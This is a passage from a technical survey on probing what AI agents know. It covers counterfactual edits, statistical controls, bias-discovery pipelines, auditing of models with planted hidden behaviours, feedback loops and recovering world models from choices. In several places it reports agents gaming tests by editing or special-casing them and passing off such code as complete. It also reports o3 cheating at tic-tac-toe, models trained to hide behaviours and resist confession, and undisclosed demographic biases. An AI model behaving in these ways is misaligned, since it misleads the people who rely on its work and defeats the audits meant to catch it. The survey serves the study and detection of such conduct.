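Answers about past behaviour are also unreliable. Kimi K2.5 endorsed many reasons at once for raising concerns about the surveillance company, and the one with the largest measured effect was not the one it cited most often. Answers also depend on how the investigator asks. A reader's comment on *Why did my model do that?* describes a task in which Kimi K2 Thinking read a file containing a secret number. The model called this legitimate 80% of the time when asked about it as a continuation of its own run, but never when given the same record as an outside observer. The commenter argues that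 the model may have no fixed opinion to report, because it computes a new one in each context.

### Testing many edits

An investigator who tries enough edits will eventually find one that seems to work. If ten edits have no effect and the investigator tests each at the 5% significance level, the probability of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, assuming the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each edit is tested at the 0.5% level and the overall risk stays below 5%. The drop in the invoice example is almost six standard errors, so it would easily be significant at this stricter level.

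Choosing the scenario can also create a false effect. Järviniemi and colleagues initially saw almost no misbehaviour, so they adjusted their scenarios until some appeared. They warn that if researchers tune a scenario containing a threat until the model misbehaves, then remove the threat, misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat was irrelevant. Tuning selects a version whose rate was high partly by chance or because of other details, so almost any change will lower it. They therefore tested their adjustments on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models. A developer who picked the invoice task because of its 24 special-cased runs should rerun the original instructions before comparing them with any changed version.

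The difference between two rates is also a poor measure for rare behaviour. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% are both four percentage points, but the first multiplies the rate by five. Järviniemi and colleagues use odds instead, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. Their statistical model is

log(odds of misbehaviour) = b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂),

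where b sets a baseline for each model and scenario, F₁ to F₁₂ are the features, and each c gives the effect of a feature's value. In the invoice example, the odds of special-casing fall from 24:6 to 6:24, a factor of 16.

### Searching for factors that a model does not mention

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the whole procedure, including the choice of edits. They looked for factors that influence a model's decisions but do not appear as reasons in its chain of thought. They call any such systematic influence a bias, whether or not it is unfair. They tested seven models on three tasks: choosing job candidates to interview, approving loans and admitting university applicants.

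The search begins by sorting the applications into ten groups of similar texts and taking three from each. A language model reads these 30 and, without seeing the tested model's answers, proposes factors that might affect the decision, such as an applicant's gender or tone. For each factor, it also writes instructions for adding it to an application, removing it, and recognising it in the reasoning. Another model discards factors whose edits would also change something else. This step removed 42% of the candidates.

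The pipeline then drops any factor that the tested model cites in more than 30% of its answers to the original applications. For each remaining factor, it creates two versions of each application, one that emphasises the factor and one that removes or reverses it, and records the model's decision on both.

Since each version gets only one answer, some decisions will differ by chance. Chance should produce about as many changes in one direction as in the other, so the researchers used McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs with different decisions to test whether one direction is significantly more common. They applied a Bonferroni correction for the number of factors and checked the reasoning in those pairs, again discarding a factor if the model cited it in more than 30% of cases. The pipeline starts with 20 applications per group and doubles that at each stage. It stops early when the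 evidence is strong or a significant result has become very unlikely, which saves about a third of the model calls.

Claude Sonnet 4 received two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about religious affiliation. It rejected one, citing the applicant's debt relative to income, and approved the other, saying that good credit outweighed the same debt. Neither answer gave religion as a reason. Across 2,500 applications, the model's approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, and it cited religion in 12.4% of the answers where the decision changed.

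| Task (applications available) | Uncited factor that raised acceptance | Models affected, of 7 | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring (1,336) | Female candidate | 5 | 2.8–5.1 |
| Hiring | Name or affiliation suggesting a Black candidate | 5 | 2.7–5.1 |
| Hiring | Spanish ability | 1 | 4.0 |
| Loans (2,500) | Female applicant | 5 | 1.5–2.8 |
| Loans | Proficient English | 3 | 2.1–4.8 |
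| Loans | Formal tone | 2 | 3.3–4.4 |
| Loans | Minority ethnicity | 2 | 2.0–6.0 |
| Loans | Minority religion | 1 | 3.7 |
| Admissions (1,500) | Female applicant | 3 | 2.6–6.0 |
| Admissions | Minority ethnicity | 4 | 2.6–5.8 |

An earlier study of the same résumés had already found by hand that gender and race affected hiring decisions. The pipeline found both effects without anyone suggesting them, along with other factors such as Spanish ability and formal tone. Results were fairly stable when the researchers ran the loan task five times on one model. A gender effect appeared in all five runs, and an English proficiency effect appeared in four.

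To check the pipeline against known answers, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour particular factors, either secretly or openly. The pipeline detected 34 of the 40 secret biases, identified their direction correctly each time, and correctly excluded all 40 open ones. Because these biases came from explicit instructions, they may be easier to find than ones a model picks up in training.

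The results are good evidence that information about gender, ethnicity and language influenced the models' decisions without appearing in their stated reasons. This makes it tacit knowledge in the sense used here, although the study did not test whether the models could have reported the influence if asked. The effects are averages of a few percentage points, so they cannot show why a model rejected a particular applicant. The decisions in a single pair, like the two loan applications, could differ by chance.

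The direction of an effect is less certain than its existence, because the effect may be confounded. For example, putting a female name on a résumé full of jobs that men more often hold may change more than the candidate's apparent gender. The researchers think such confounding is unlikely to explain everything, because the pattern recurs across tasks and developers. The pipeline also misses factors that nobody proposes or that a model mentions but wrongly dismisses. Grok 4.1 Fast often commented on applicants' backgrounds, and in loan decisions called them "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The pipeline counts such a remark as citing the factor, so it drops the factor even if the factor influenced the decision.

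### Agents that take many steps

Comparing an agent's behavior under two sets of instructions is harder than comparing two yes-or-no loan decisions. An agent may take a hundred actions, and changing its instructions can alter what it does from the first step. The investigator has to decide what counts as doing the same thing in two different situations.

*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) shows how a literal comparison goes wrong. It considers what an agent would have done in another situation, given what it did in a single run. Earlier methods answer this token by token. A program can sample a token by adding a random number to each token's score and choosing the highest total. These methods work out which random numbers fit the token the agent produced, then reuse them in the new situation. This always makes the same token more likely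 there.

Suppose an agent playing a text adventure meets a bear and chooses option 2, to hide. In another scene it meets a lion, and option 2 is to face it. The token-by-token method makes "2" more likely, so it predicts that an agent that has just been cautious will be reckless.

Pona and colleagues instead describe each action by a feature that keeps its meaning across situations, in this case whether the action is cautious. Their method has three steps. It infers which random influences could have led to a cautious action with the bear, uses them to predict whether the agent would be cautious with the lion, and then chooses among the actions that fit the prediction. If a is an action in the new situation s′ and y is the predicted feature, the last step uses Bayes' rule:

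P(a given y, s′) = P(y given a, s′) × P(a given s′) / P(y given s′).

In an invented example, the agent with the lion would normally choose option 1 in 20% of cases, option 2 in 30% and option 3 in 50%, and only options 1 and 3 are cautious. If the method predicts caution, option 2 is ruled out and the probabilities of options 1 and 3 rise to 20/70 and 50/70, or about 29% and 71%.

The researchers tested the method on small, old models. In one experiment, they altered GPT-2 XL's internals so that it would write biographies of women instead of men, and checked whether the profession stayed the same. The most likely profession changed in 40% of cases with the older token-by-token method and in 4% with theirs. In another experiment, they replaced a word in the opening of an online comment, and the most likely emotion in the continuation changed in 32% of cases with the older method and in 2%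 with theirs. These results are less impressive than they look, because the method uses the profession or emotion to construct the new text, and the test then checks whether that same feature stayed constant. The agent experiments, which used text adventures, were only illustrations.

A probe that compares rates still depends on how B, the behavior being counted, is defined. Zhong and colleagues found four ways in which agents pass tests dishonestly: editing the tests, special-casing them, redefining what it means for two values to be equal, and keeping a count of calls so that the same input can produce different answers. If the invoice developer counts only special-casing, an agent that switches to redefining equality will appear to have stopped cheating. It would be better to define B as passing the visible tests with code that does not implement the specification. A definition as broad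 as "the code has a fault" would count honest mistakes along with deliberate shortcuts.

In a long run, an investigator may also want to know which step made the difference. Gerson and Aditya measured this by restarting a run immediately before and immediately after an action, and letting the agent continue 20 times from each point. If A₀, A₁ and so on are the agent's actions, x is the prompt and m is the outcome they measured, the effect of action Aᵢ is

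E[m given x, A₀, …, Aᵢ] − E[m given x, A₀, …, Aᵢ₋₁],

where E is the average over the continuations. They applied this to four of o3's tic-tac-toe runs. The model was more likely to cheat after it had tried to read the opponent's source code, even though the attempt always failed and so taught it nothing about the program. The authors call this moderate evidence, which seems right, since 20 continuations give imprecise estimates and they studied only a few runs.

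The same method revealed no clear turning point for GPT-5. In one run, the largest effects came from actions such as starting the practice game, and the model's preference for buying hints grew gradually. Gerson and Aditya suggest that resampling individual sentences of the reasoning might reveal more, but the companies' interfaces do not allow this for these models.

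## What does repeated feedback from an evaluator add, and can it supply the knowledge it seems to find?

Investigators can rarely tell what an agent knows by changing a single instruction, so they usually run many probes and base later ones on earlier results. Feedback can go to the investigator, who uses it to choose the next probe, or to the agent, which uses it to try again. An agent that receives feedback may learn from it the fact that the investigator is looking for.

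### Two loops

In the investigator's loop, every probe runs on a fresh copy of the agent:

1. List the possible explanations of the agent's behaviour.
2. Choose a probe for which these explanations predict different results, and run it on a fresh copy.
3. Drop or revise the explanations that predicted wrongly.
4. Return to step 2. Stop when one explanation has correctly predicted several new results, or when the budget runs out.

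In the agent's loop, the same agent continues with a record of what has happened so far:

1. Give the agent the task and let it make an attempt.
2. Have the evaluator judge the attempt.
3. If the attempt passes, stop and record a success.
4. If it fails, add the attempt and the feedback to the agent's context and return to step 1. After K failed attempts, stop and record a failure.

*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures performance in the agent's loop as the share of tasks that a model solves within K attempts. The model draws each attempt from P(attempt given x, H), where x is the task and H is the record of earlier attempts and feedback. Under the more usual measure, Pass@K, the model makes K independent attempts, each drawn from P(attempt given x). Success under Pass@K therefore depends only on the model and the task, while success in the loop may also depend on what H contains.

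On 28 domain-reasoning tasks, independent attempts solved at most about 14%, while Claude Opus 4.7 solved 50% within five attempts when a critic commented on each failure. Yen and colleagues also found that critics who could see the grading rubric tended to help models meet far more of the requirements they had failed than critics who could not. This is probably because the critiques revealed part of the rubric.

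A probe in the investigator's loop can also reveal the fact it is meant to test. But a fresh copy of the agent can learn only from the current probe, and the investigator can check that probe's text for the fact.

### How well the investigator's loop works

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested the investigator's loop on models in which they had planted hidden behaviours. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, four for each of 14 behaviours. One behaviour is to give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. Another is to write code that special-cases the tests of an impossible coding problem, then present it as a complete solution. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and half from invented documents that described it. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained every model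 not to confess its behaviour, using one of two methods.

The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could write the target's standing instructions and talk to it, and in most configurations it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it named ten candidate behaviours, and a separate model checked whether any of them was right. The researchers ran this 16 times for each combination of target and tool.

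The investigator saw the target's replies but was not told whether its guesses were correct, so it could not reach the answer by elimination. Allowing ten guesses is still generous, because someone auditing a real agent would not know which of the ten to believe.

With plain chat, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Three of the tools gave it other ways to sample text from the target. It could dictate the first words of a reply, have the target write the user's next message, or have it continue plain text outside any conversation. When the investigator used these tools directly, they did not raise its success rate (34.5 to 35.0%). When an auxiliary model generated a varied batch of prompts for each tool and returned all the results, success rose to 51.6%, 53.2% and 58.0% respectively.

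Most of that benefit evidently came from trying many different inputs, which the investigator seldom did on its own. In two thirds of the runs where the plain text-completion tool was available, the investigator never used it.

The model that favoured Anthropic's researchers shows how the loop can work. With plain chat, the investigator rarely found this behaviour. When the auxiliary model had the target write users' messages, the target invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator tested this hypothesis with a counterfactual probe. It held the same kind of conversation while posing as an employee of different AI companies, and the target responded differently depending on the company. The investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

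Tools that work on the target's activations helped less. Some translate activations into words or into features with a recognisable theme, and others alter the activations to change what the target says. On the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the average success rate with five such tools was 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for plain chat. On models that had learned from conversations and had the same training against confession, the rates were 34.4% and 33.5%. On models with the stronger training against confession, the investigator did slightly worse with these tools than without them.

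Sheshadri and colleagues call the difference between what a tool can reveal and what an investigator achieves with it the "tool-to-agent gap". In one case, a tool for reading activations gave the investigator a good clue by finding features about the input and output formats of programming contests in the model that special-cased tests. The investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behaviour. Another tool altered the target's activations to make it more honest. The altered models often admitted to faults they did not have, the investigator pursued these false leads, and success with this tool fell to 22.3%.

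A failed search is therefore weak evidence that there was nothing to find. On the hardest group of models, no tool raised success by more than 2.1 percentage points over plain chat. A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 might do better, particularly where the evidence was available but Haiku misread it.

### How much the agent gains from feedback

An agent that receives feedback over several rounds may improve only because each new attempt gives it more time to think and another chance to be lucky. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, separated these effects by having 13 open models solve problems in up to ten attempts. In one condition, the model simply tried again and could see its earlier attempts. In another, it wrote feedback for itself. In a third, another model acted as its teacher, and the paper reports each student's results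 with the best available teacher.

| Type of problem | Gain from retrying | Gain with own feedback | Gain with best teacher | Gain from retrying as a share of gain with best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics | 20.7 | 24.7 | 36.9 | 56% |
| Competitive programming | 17.8 | 23.8 | 35.1 | 51% |
| Linguistic puzzles | 7.6 | 9.1 | 17.6 | 43% |
| Grid puzzles | 11.6 | 17.1 | 23.1 | 50% |

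Measured in percentage points, retrying alone produced about half the gain achieved with the best teacher. The true share may be slightly higher, because choosing the best teacher after seeing the results favours teachers who were lucky. The remaining gain is too large to attribute to luck alone. Cupiał and colleagues conclude that useful feedback has to contain guidance beyond a request to try again. Such guidance may include the knowledge the investigator is looking for.

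Agents also make poor use of feedback. In experiments published in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had to discover a hidden judge's preferences. It wrote a prompt from which a smaller model generated poems, sent batches of the poems to the judge for scoring, and revised the prompt. Two changes together roughly doubled the agent's final score at every scoring budget. One was a note that said near-perfect scores were possible and gave general advice on how to search. The other was to replace the agent with a fresh copy whenever it submitted its work, and to give the copy its predecessor's summary and results. Telling the agent to work harder was less effective. In 13 of 15 runs it eventually announced that it had run out of ideas, having used less than half of its budget on average.

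The doubling shows that the agent could search much better than it did by default, so the note elicited a skill. It does not suggest that the agent already knew the judge's tastes, which it could learn only from the scores. Part of the effect may not be elicitation, because the note also included the information that a score of around 4 was far from the best possible. Adding only the statement about what was achievable raised GPT-5.5's result from 0.133 to 0.412 on a normalised scale.

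Feedback can also make an agent look more ignorant than it is. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) studied why agents repeat actions that have just failed, using six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Each test paused an agent's run just before it called a tool or wrote a program. Gumaan measured the probability of a particular faulty action, added that action and its error message to the record, and measured the probability again. The faulty action's average probability among four candidate actions rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

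To find out why, Gumaan kept the faulty action in the record and changed only the feedback. In one version the feedback was neutral: it acknowledged the action without indicating whether it had worked. The total change then splits into two parts:

log P(after failure) − log P(before) = [log P(after neutral) − log P(before)] + [log P(after failure) − log P(after neutral)].

The first bracket measures the effect of having the action in the record, and the second measures the effect of marking it as a failure. For the smallest model, on tool calls, the brackets came to 21.7 and 2.2, using natural logarithms. Across the experiments, the presence of the action accounted for 83% of the effect, so the models were mostly copying. When the task was to repair a program, the error message made the faulty program slightly less likely than the neutral message did, so the feedback had some influence, but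 less than copying.

So an agent that repeats a mistake after a clear verdict may have understood the verdict. It is uncertain whether this happens in frontier models, because the models in these tests were tiny and the larger ones among them copied less. Gumaan fitted a trend line and estimated that the effect would disappear somewhere between 20 and 79 billion parameters, but warns against relying on that estimate.

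The method can be applied to larger agents more safely than the result can. The invoice developer could save a run just after the agent's first report, then continue it 30 times with each of three messages: that the code failed, that it passed, or that it arrived. If the agent admits the missing check only after hearing that the code failed, the admission depends largely on the verdict. Gumaan's free-running tests also show why the developer should not simply erase the failed attempt and start over. With a small model that always chose its most probable next token, erasing failures increased the share of failed actions that were exact repeats from 31% to 80%, because the same context led to the same action. An agent that samples its tokens would repeat itself less.

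### Ten verdicts can single out one answer among 1,024

An evaluator can reveal an answer without ever stating it. Suppose, in an invented variant of the invoice task, that invoices above a threshold need a manager's approval. The threshold is a whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,024, and only the evaluator knows it. The agent asks whether the threshold is above 512, then halves the remaining range with each further question. After ten yes-or-no verdicts, it has the exact figure. Someone who saw only the final code might think the agent had known the company's policy from the start.

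The same reasoning gives a limit on what verdicts can supply. Suppose there are N equally likely answers and the agent starts with no information about which is right. Each verdict has two possible values, so n verdicts can arrive in at most 2ⁿ different sequences. The agent's final answer can depend only on the sequence it received, so it has at most 2ⁿ different final answers, and each is right in only one of the N cases. Therefore

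P(correct answer) ≤ 2ⁿ / N.

With ten verdicts and 1,024 possible answers, the limit is 1, so the evaluator could have supplied the whole answer. With ten verdicts and about a million possible answers, the limit is about 0.1%, so a correct answer would be strong evidence that the agent had information from somewhere else. The possible answers are seldom equally likely. An agent can often guess that the answer is a round number, for example, and the investigator has to replace 1/N with the probability of the agent's best guess.

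Actual verdicts often carry much less information than this limit allows. If the agent can only submit an amount and hear whether it is exactly right, ten verdicts let it test at most ten amounts, so its chance of finding the right one among 1,024 is about 1%. Scores and written critiques can carry more information. Three scores from 0 to 10 can form 1,331 sequences, enough in principle to single out one of the 1,024 amounts, and a written critique can contain the answer itself.

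When there are only a few possible answers, an agent can find the right one without learning from the feedback. If a question has four options and the loop stops at the first correct one, an agent that guesses at random every time will succeed within ten attempts with probability 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. The missing check in the original invoice task is a similar case. If the specification contains a dozen requirements, four well-chosen yes-or-no verdicts are enough to identify the one the code doesn't meet. Even "not accepted" with no explanation gives the agent a reason to reread the requirements.

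Many experiments deliberately give the evaluator the answer. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), the model that writes the feedback sees the correct answer, and the solver gets up to ten rounds. Cupiał and colleagues withheld such information from their teachers by default, because small models tended to accidentally reveal the solution. But giving the evaluator the answer does not guarantee that the solver will reach it. In *Feedback Friction*, improvement tended to level off within the ten rounds.

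### Controls for the source of the knowledge

The counting argument shows when an evaluator could have supplied a fact. To find out whether it did, the investigator has to rerun the loop with one part changed.

| Control | What the investigator changes | Result that points to the evaluator as the source |
|---|---|---|
| Sham feedback | Replaces the feedback with messages that carry no information about the attempts | The agent no longer finds the fact |
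| Evaluator without the fact | Keeps the agent but uses an evaluator that cannot know the fact | The agent no longer finds the fact |
| Agent without the fact | Keeps the evaluator but uses an agent known to lack the fact | The agent finds the fact anyway |

Sham feedback, which carries no information, is the easiest control to arrange. In *When Correctness Feedback Erases Evidence* (2026), models audited formal specifications for programs and looked for examples that a checker could certify. They succeeded in 59.0% of 144 cases with independent attempts, 49.3% over several rounds with sham feedback, and 27.1% over the same number of rounds with real feedback. They succeeded in 32 fewer cases with real feedback than with sham feedback. An investigator who had used only the loop with real feedback would have greatly underestimated what the models could find.

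The sham messages should be neutral, such as "received, please continue". An agent told that its correct answer failed may drop it and so appear not to have known it.

It is harder to ensure that an evaluator lacks the fact when the evaluator is a language model, because nobody has a full list of what the model knows. *ReflexGrad* (Kadu and Krishnan, 2026) has this problem with an agent that does household chores in a text simulation. After each action, a language model scores the agent's progress from 0 to 10. Every three steps, the system revises the agent's instructions based on recent results. After five low scores in a row, it makes a separate call to diagnose the problem and write a new plan. The system raised the share of completed tasks from 46.3% to 88.1% with GPT-5, and from 35.1% to 75.4% with the much smaller Qwen-3-8B, without any worked demonstrations.

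In one run, the agent tried to heat a tomato on the stove and received scores of 2, 2, 1 and 1. The diagnosis that followed was that heating requires a microwave, and the agent then completed the task. Kadu and Krishnan ask whether their evaluator is "a hidden demonstration", since it may know about the microwave from its training and reveal this through the scores. They concede that this is possible, but offer two pieces of evidence that it is not the main source of the improvement. The gain was nearly the same for both models, although the smaller one should know less about the simulation. And of the 33 tasks that Qwen failed in a typical run, 21 failed because the agent did not know which appliance or object an action required. If the scores carried that knowledge, they should have revealed it to the agent.

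Neither argument is decisive. Both models may know enough about kitchens to give useful scores. The failures show that the evaluator did not supply the fact in those 21 tasks, but it may have done so in others. A more direct test would keep the agent and replace the evaluator with a program that reports only whether the state of the room has changed.

The system also uses the same model for acting, scoring and diagnosing. If the diagnosis contains the word "microwave", the model may well have known about it from the start, even though the agent did not use it while acting. In that case, the loop has done what prompting for recall did in the experiments by Yan and colleagues. An investigator cannot make this argument when the evaluator is a different model.

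To test an agent that lacks a fact, the investigator needs facts that no model could have learned in training. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance or Incompetence?*, built 15 office tasks around invented company conventions and put the conventions in a separate document. In a costing task, for example, overhead is 12% and compounds at every level of assembly, and a missing price counts as zero. With identical task instructions, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 51 of 75 runs (68.0%) with the document and none of 75 without it. The document's content mattered, not just its presence, because on the costing task the model passed all five runs with the correct document and none of five with a version that contained plausible but wrong conventions.

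These experiments did not include a feedback loop, but the tasks would suit one. The investigator could withhold the document, run the loop, and count how often the agent passes. Since the agent is known to lack the conventions, any success must come from the feedback or from lucky guesses. Tian and colleagues expect that an agent criticising its own work will rarely recover such conventions, which seems right, because the task contains no trace of them. An outside evaluator, however, might know the conventions and reveal them through its feedback.

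How easily the evaluator could leak the conventions depends on how it reports results. Suppose the overhead rate has 64 plausible values, the compounding rule two, and the rules for missing prices and circular references four each. That makes 64 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 2,048 combinations. With one pass-or-fail verdict on the whole task, an agent that knows none of the conventions would need about a thousand attempts on average. With a separate verdict on each convention, the agent can work on all four at once and needs at most 64 attempts. If it is also told whether its overhead rate is too high or too low, seven are enough.

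The investigator also needs to check that the agent can succeed when it has the fact. Otherwise, its failure in the feedback loop is not evidence about what it knows. Even with the document, Qwen3.6-Plus failed all five runs of the costing task and all five of a task about contract clauses. When Tian and colleagues put the conventions and data for these tasks into an ordinary conversation, the model recited every convention correctly and solved the tasks in all 20 trials. It had the knowledge, and probably failed the original runs because of the files, the tools or the output format.

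Invented figures for the original invoice task show what the controls can and cannot establish. Suppose the agent adds the missing check in 24 of 30 runs after up to three verdicts of "not accepted", and in 20 of 30 when it gets neutral messages instead of the verdicts. When the developer keeps the evaluator but deletes the rule about negative quantities from the specification, the agent adds the check in only 4 of 30. The agent evidently gets the rule from the specification and hardly needs the verdicts. But it may have noticed the missing check only when a neutral message led it to reread the specification. To find out what the agent knew when it reported success, the developer needs to probe it before any feedback.

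### Training on feedback

Feedback given while an agent runs stays in its context, so deleting that feedback restores the original agent. Training on feedback changes the model's weights, so later tests measure a different model. Hüyük, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe an early example of such training in *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback*. They trained Phi-3 mini, a small model, on puzzles such as one in which Dave is happy if Anna and Bill are both happy or if he gets at least ten sweets. The model had to answer whether Dave is happy, and then whether he would be if Anna were unhappy regardless of her sweets. Some versions of the training used correct answers, and others used preferences for the model's correct answers over its incorrect ones.

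In three more realistic problems, in medicine, engineering and school mathematics, training on both kinds of question cut the error rate to 42–53% of its original level. These tests used the same cause and effect as the training. Hüyük and colleagues point out that such tests cannot distinguish a model that has learned to reason from one that recalls its training examples, so they also tested other relationships. When training had covered A's effect on B and B's effect on C, errors about A's effect on C fell to 58–69% of the original level. When training had covered the same cause but a different effect, errors rose to 117–204%.

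A correct answer after training is weak evidence that the original model could reason this way, although their title calls the process elicitation. The evidence is somewhat stronger for the versions that used preferences, because the model had produced the preferred answers itself. Even then, the training supplied far more than ten verdicts on which of its answers were right. An investigator who has to train an agent to bring out a fact should compare it with a copy that received equal training on unrelated questions, and test both on relationships that the training did not cover.

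## How much of an agent's knowledge can be worked out from its choices alone?

An investigator who distrusts an agent's answers and cannot see its reasoning can still learn a great deal from its choices, provided the investigator knows what the agent is trying to achieve and roughly how good it is at achieving it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that anyone who can set goals for a sufficiently capable agent and watch its choices can calculate how its environment works, to within a stated error.

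Planning works out what to do from an environment and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning works out the goal from the environment and an agent's behaviour. With their theorem, Richens and colleagues complete this set of related problems by working out the environment from the goal and the behaviour.

### What the theorem assumes

The environment has a finite number of states, at least two actions, and a fixed probability P that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, for each choice of s, a and s′. The agent can get from any state to any other and always sees which state it is in. In this theorem, a world model is a set of estimates P̂ of these probabilities.

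The simplest goal is to reach a particular state or take a particular action in that state, either now, at the next step or eventually. Several such goals can form a sequence that the agent must complete in order. The number of goals in the sequence is its depth, n. A goal can also offer alternatives. In Richens and colleagues' example, a maintenance robot may either repair a machine through a fixed series of actions or find an engineer and report the fault.

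The failure rate δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible strategy. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best strategy. If the best strategy succeeds half the time and δ is 0.04, the agent must succeed at least 48% of the time. The theorem also assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation.

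### Finding where the choice switches

Suppose, in an invented example, that a robot works in a building with a sticky door. Each push opens the door with probability 0.3, and the door then closes again. An investigator who does not know this probability gives the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- Push now, wherever you are. Then go to the door and push it ten times, returning to it after each attempt, so that it opens at most k times.
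- Wait now. Then do the same at the door, so that it opens more than k times.

These are the goals from the proof, with a door added. Both alternatives require the same ten attempts, and the robot cannot influence how often the door opens, so its first action amounts to a bet on how many times it will open. Each attempt counts as two goals (push the door, then get the required result), and adding the first action gives a depth of 2 × 10 + 1 = 21.

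The investigator repeats the instruction with different values of k and records only the first action.

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | Wait |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Wait |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Wait |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Push |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Push |

A perfect robot switches from waiting to pushing at k = 3, so the investigator estimates the probability as 3/10 = 0.3. The estimate is exactly right only by luck, since any true probability between about 0.26 and 0.35 would produce the same switch. More attempts would narrow that range.

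A less capable robot may not switch at exactly the right point. With δ = 0.4, it may choose the worse bet whenever that bet is at least 60% as likely to succeed as the better one. At k = 2, the worse bet's chance of success is 0.38, just over 60% of the better bet's 0.62, so the robot may already push. If it does, the estimate would be 0.2. At k = 1 and k = 3, the difference is too large for it to choose wrongly.

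The investigator recovers the whole world model by repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state. Only a number changes between runs, just as only the price of hints changed in Gerson and Aditya's tic-tac-toe experiment.

### How accurate the estimate is

Let X be the number of openings in N attempts, and let k* be the smallest k at which the agent bets on "at most k". That bet implies that P(X ≤ k*) is at least (1 − δ) times P(X > k*). The opposite bet at k* − 1 implies that P(X ≥ k*) is at least (1 − δ) times P(X < k*). Since the two probabilities in each comparison add up to 1, both P(X ≤ k*) and P(X ≥ k*) are at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). When δ is small, this bound is just under a half, so k* lies near the middle of the distribution.

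A standard result, the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, gives the distance. The chance that X lies t or more standard deviations above its mean is at most 1/(1 + t²), and the same holds below it. This can be as large as (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) only if t² ≤ 1/(1 − δ). The mean of X is NP and its standard deviation is √(NP(1 − P)), so

|k* − NP| ≤ √(NP(1 − P)/(1 − δ)).

Dividing by N and replacing N with (n − 1)/2 gives the bound in the theorem:

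|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.04, the error is at most about 0.10 for goals of depth 51 (25 attempts) and 0.05 for depth 201 (100 attempts). Even a poor agent's choices reveal the probability if its goals are long enough; with δ = 0.9, the bound falls to 0.05 at depth 2,001.

The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. With P = 0.01, δ = 0.04 and n = 51, the bound is about 0.02, twice the true value. With 25 attempts, a perfect agent bets on zero occurrences whenever P is below about 2.7%, so it makes the same choices whether the event happens 1% of the time or never. A 1% event changes its bets only when there are at least 69 attempts. An agent can therefore do well on all the shorter goals without learning how often a rare failure occurs, or that it occurs at all.

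Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes reveals nothing about the size of these probabilities. If the robot's only goal is for the door to be open at the next step, its decision to push instead of kick shows only that pushing is at least as likely to work. Both actions might work 1% of the time or 99%. Repeated attempts let the investigator estimate the size by comparing the event with a known count.

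### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible results. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random exploration, with ten agents for each length. The experiment used a simpler set of bets than the proof. In the sticky door example, the robot would choose between ten failures in a row, which has probability 0.7¹⁰ = 0.028, and k openings in a row. It would prefer the openings when k is 1 or 2 (0.3 and 0.09) and the failures when k is 3 (0.027). The method takes the midpoint, 2.5, as the point of indifference and solves P^2.5 = (1 − P)^10 for P, the estimated probability that the door opens, which gives 0.28.

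The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities for some of the agents.

| Steps of exploration | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 100 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

All of these agents violated the theorem's main assumption. They failed completely at some goals no matter how long they had explored, so their worst-case δ was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee. The method still recovered the environment fairly well from agents that did well on average.

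Beyond a depth of about 100, longer goals hardly reduced the error. The remaining error probably comes from the agents' own mistakes about the environment, because longer goals measure an agent's beliefs more precisely but cannot correct them. The experiment is weaker evidence about agents in general, since Richens and colleagues had built these agents to plan with an explicit world model. It shows that choices can reveal such a model, but not whether an agent built differently would acquire one.

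### Agents that act at random or cannot see everything

Two of the theorem's assumptions fail for language-model agents, which act partly at random and seldom see everything relevant. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases.

For an agent that acts at random, the investigator looks for the k at which one first action becomes more likely than the other. The proof now requires δ to be below 0.5. An agent with δ = 0.5 could toss a fair coin between the two bets every time, which would satisfy the requirement and reveal nothing. The error after N attempts is at most

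√(2P(1 − P)L/N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = log(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)).

With P = 0.5, δ = 0.04 and 25 attempts, the bound is about 0.18, compared with 0.10 for an agent that always makes the same choice. The bound also assumes that the agent's choice probabilities are known. In practice, an investigator would have to estimate them from repeated runs at each k, which adds error.

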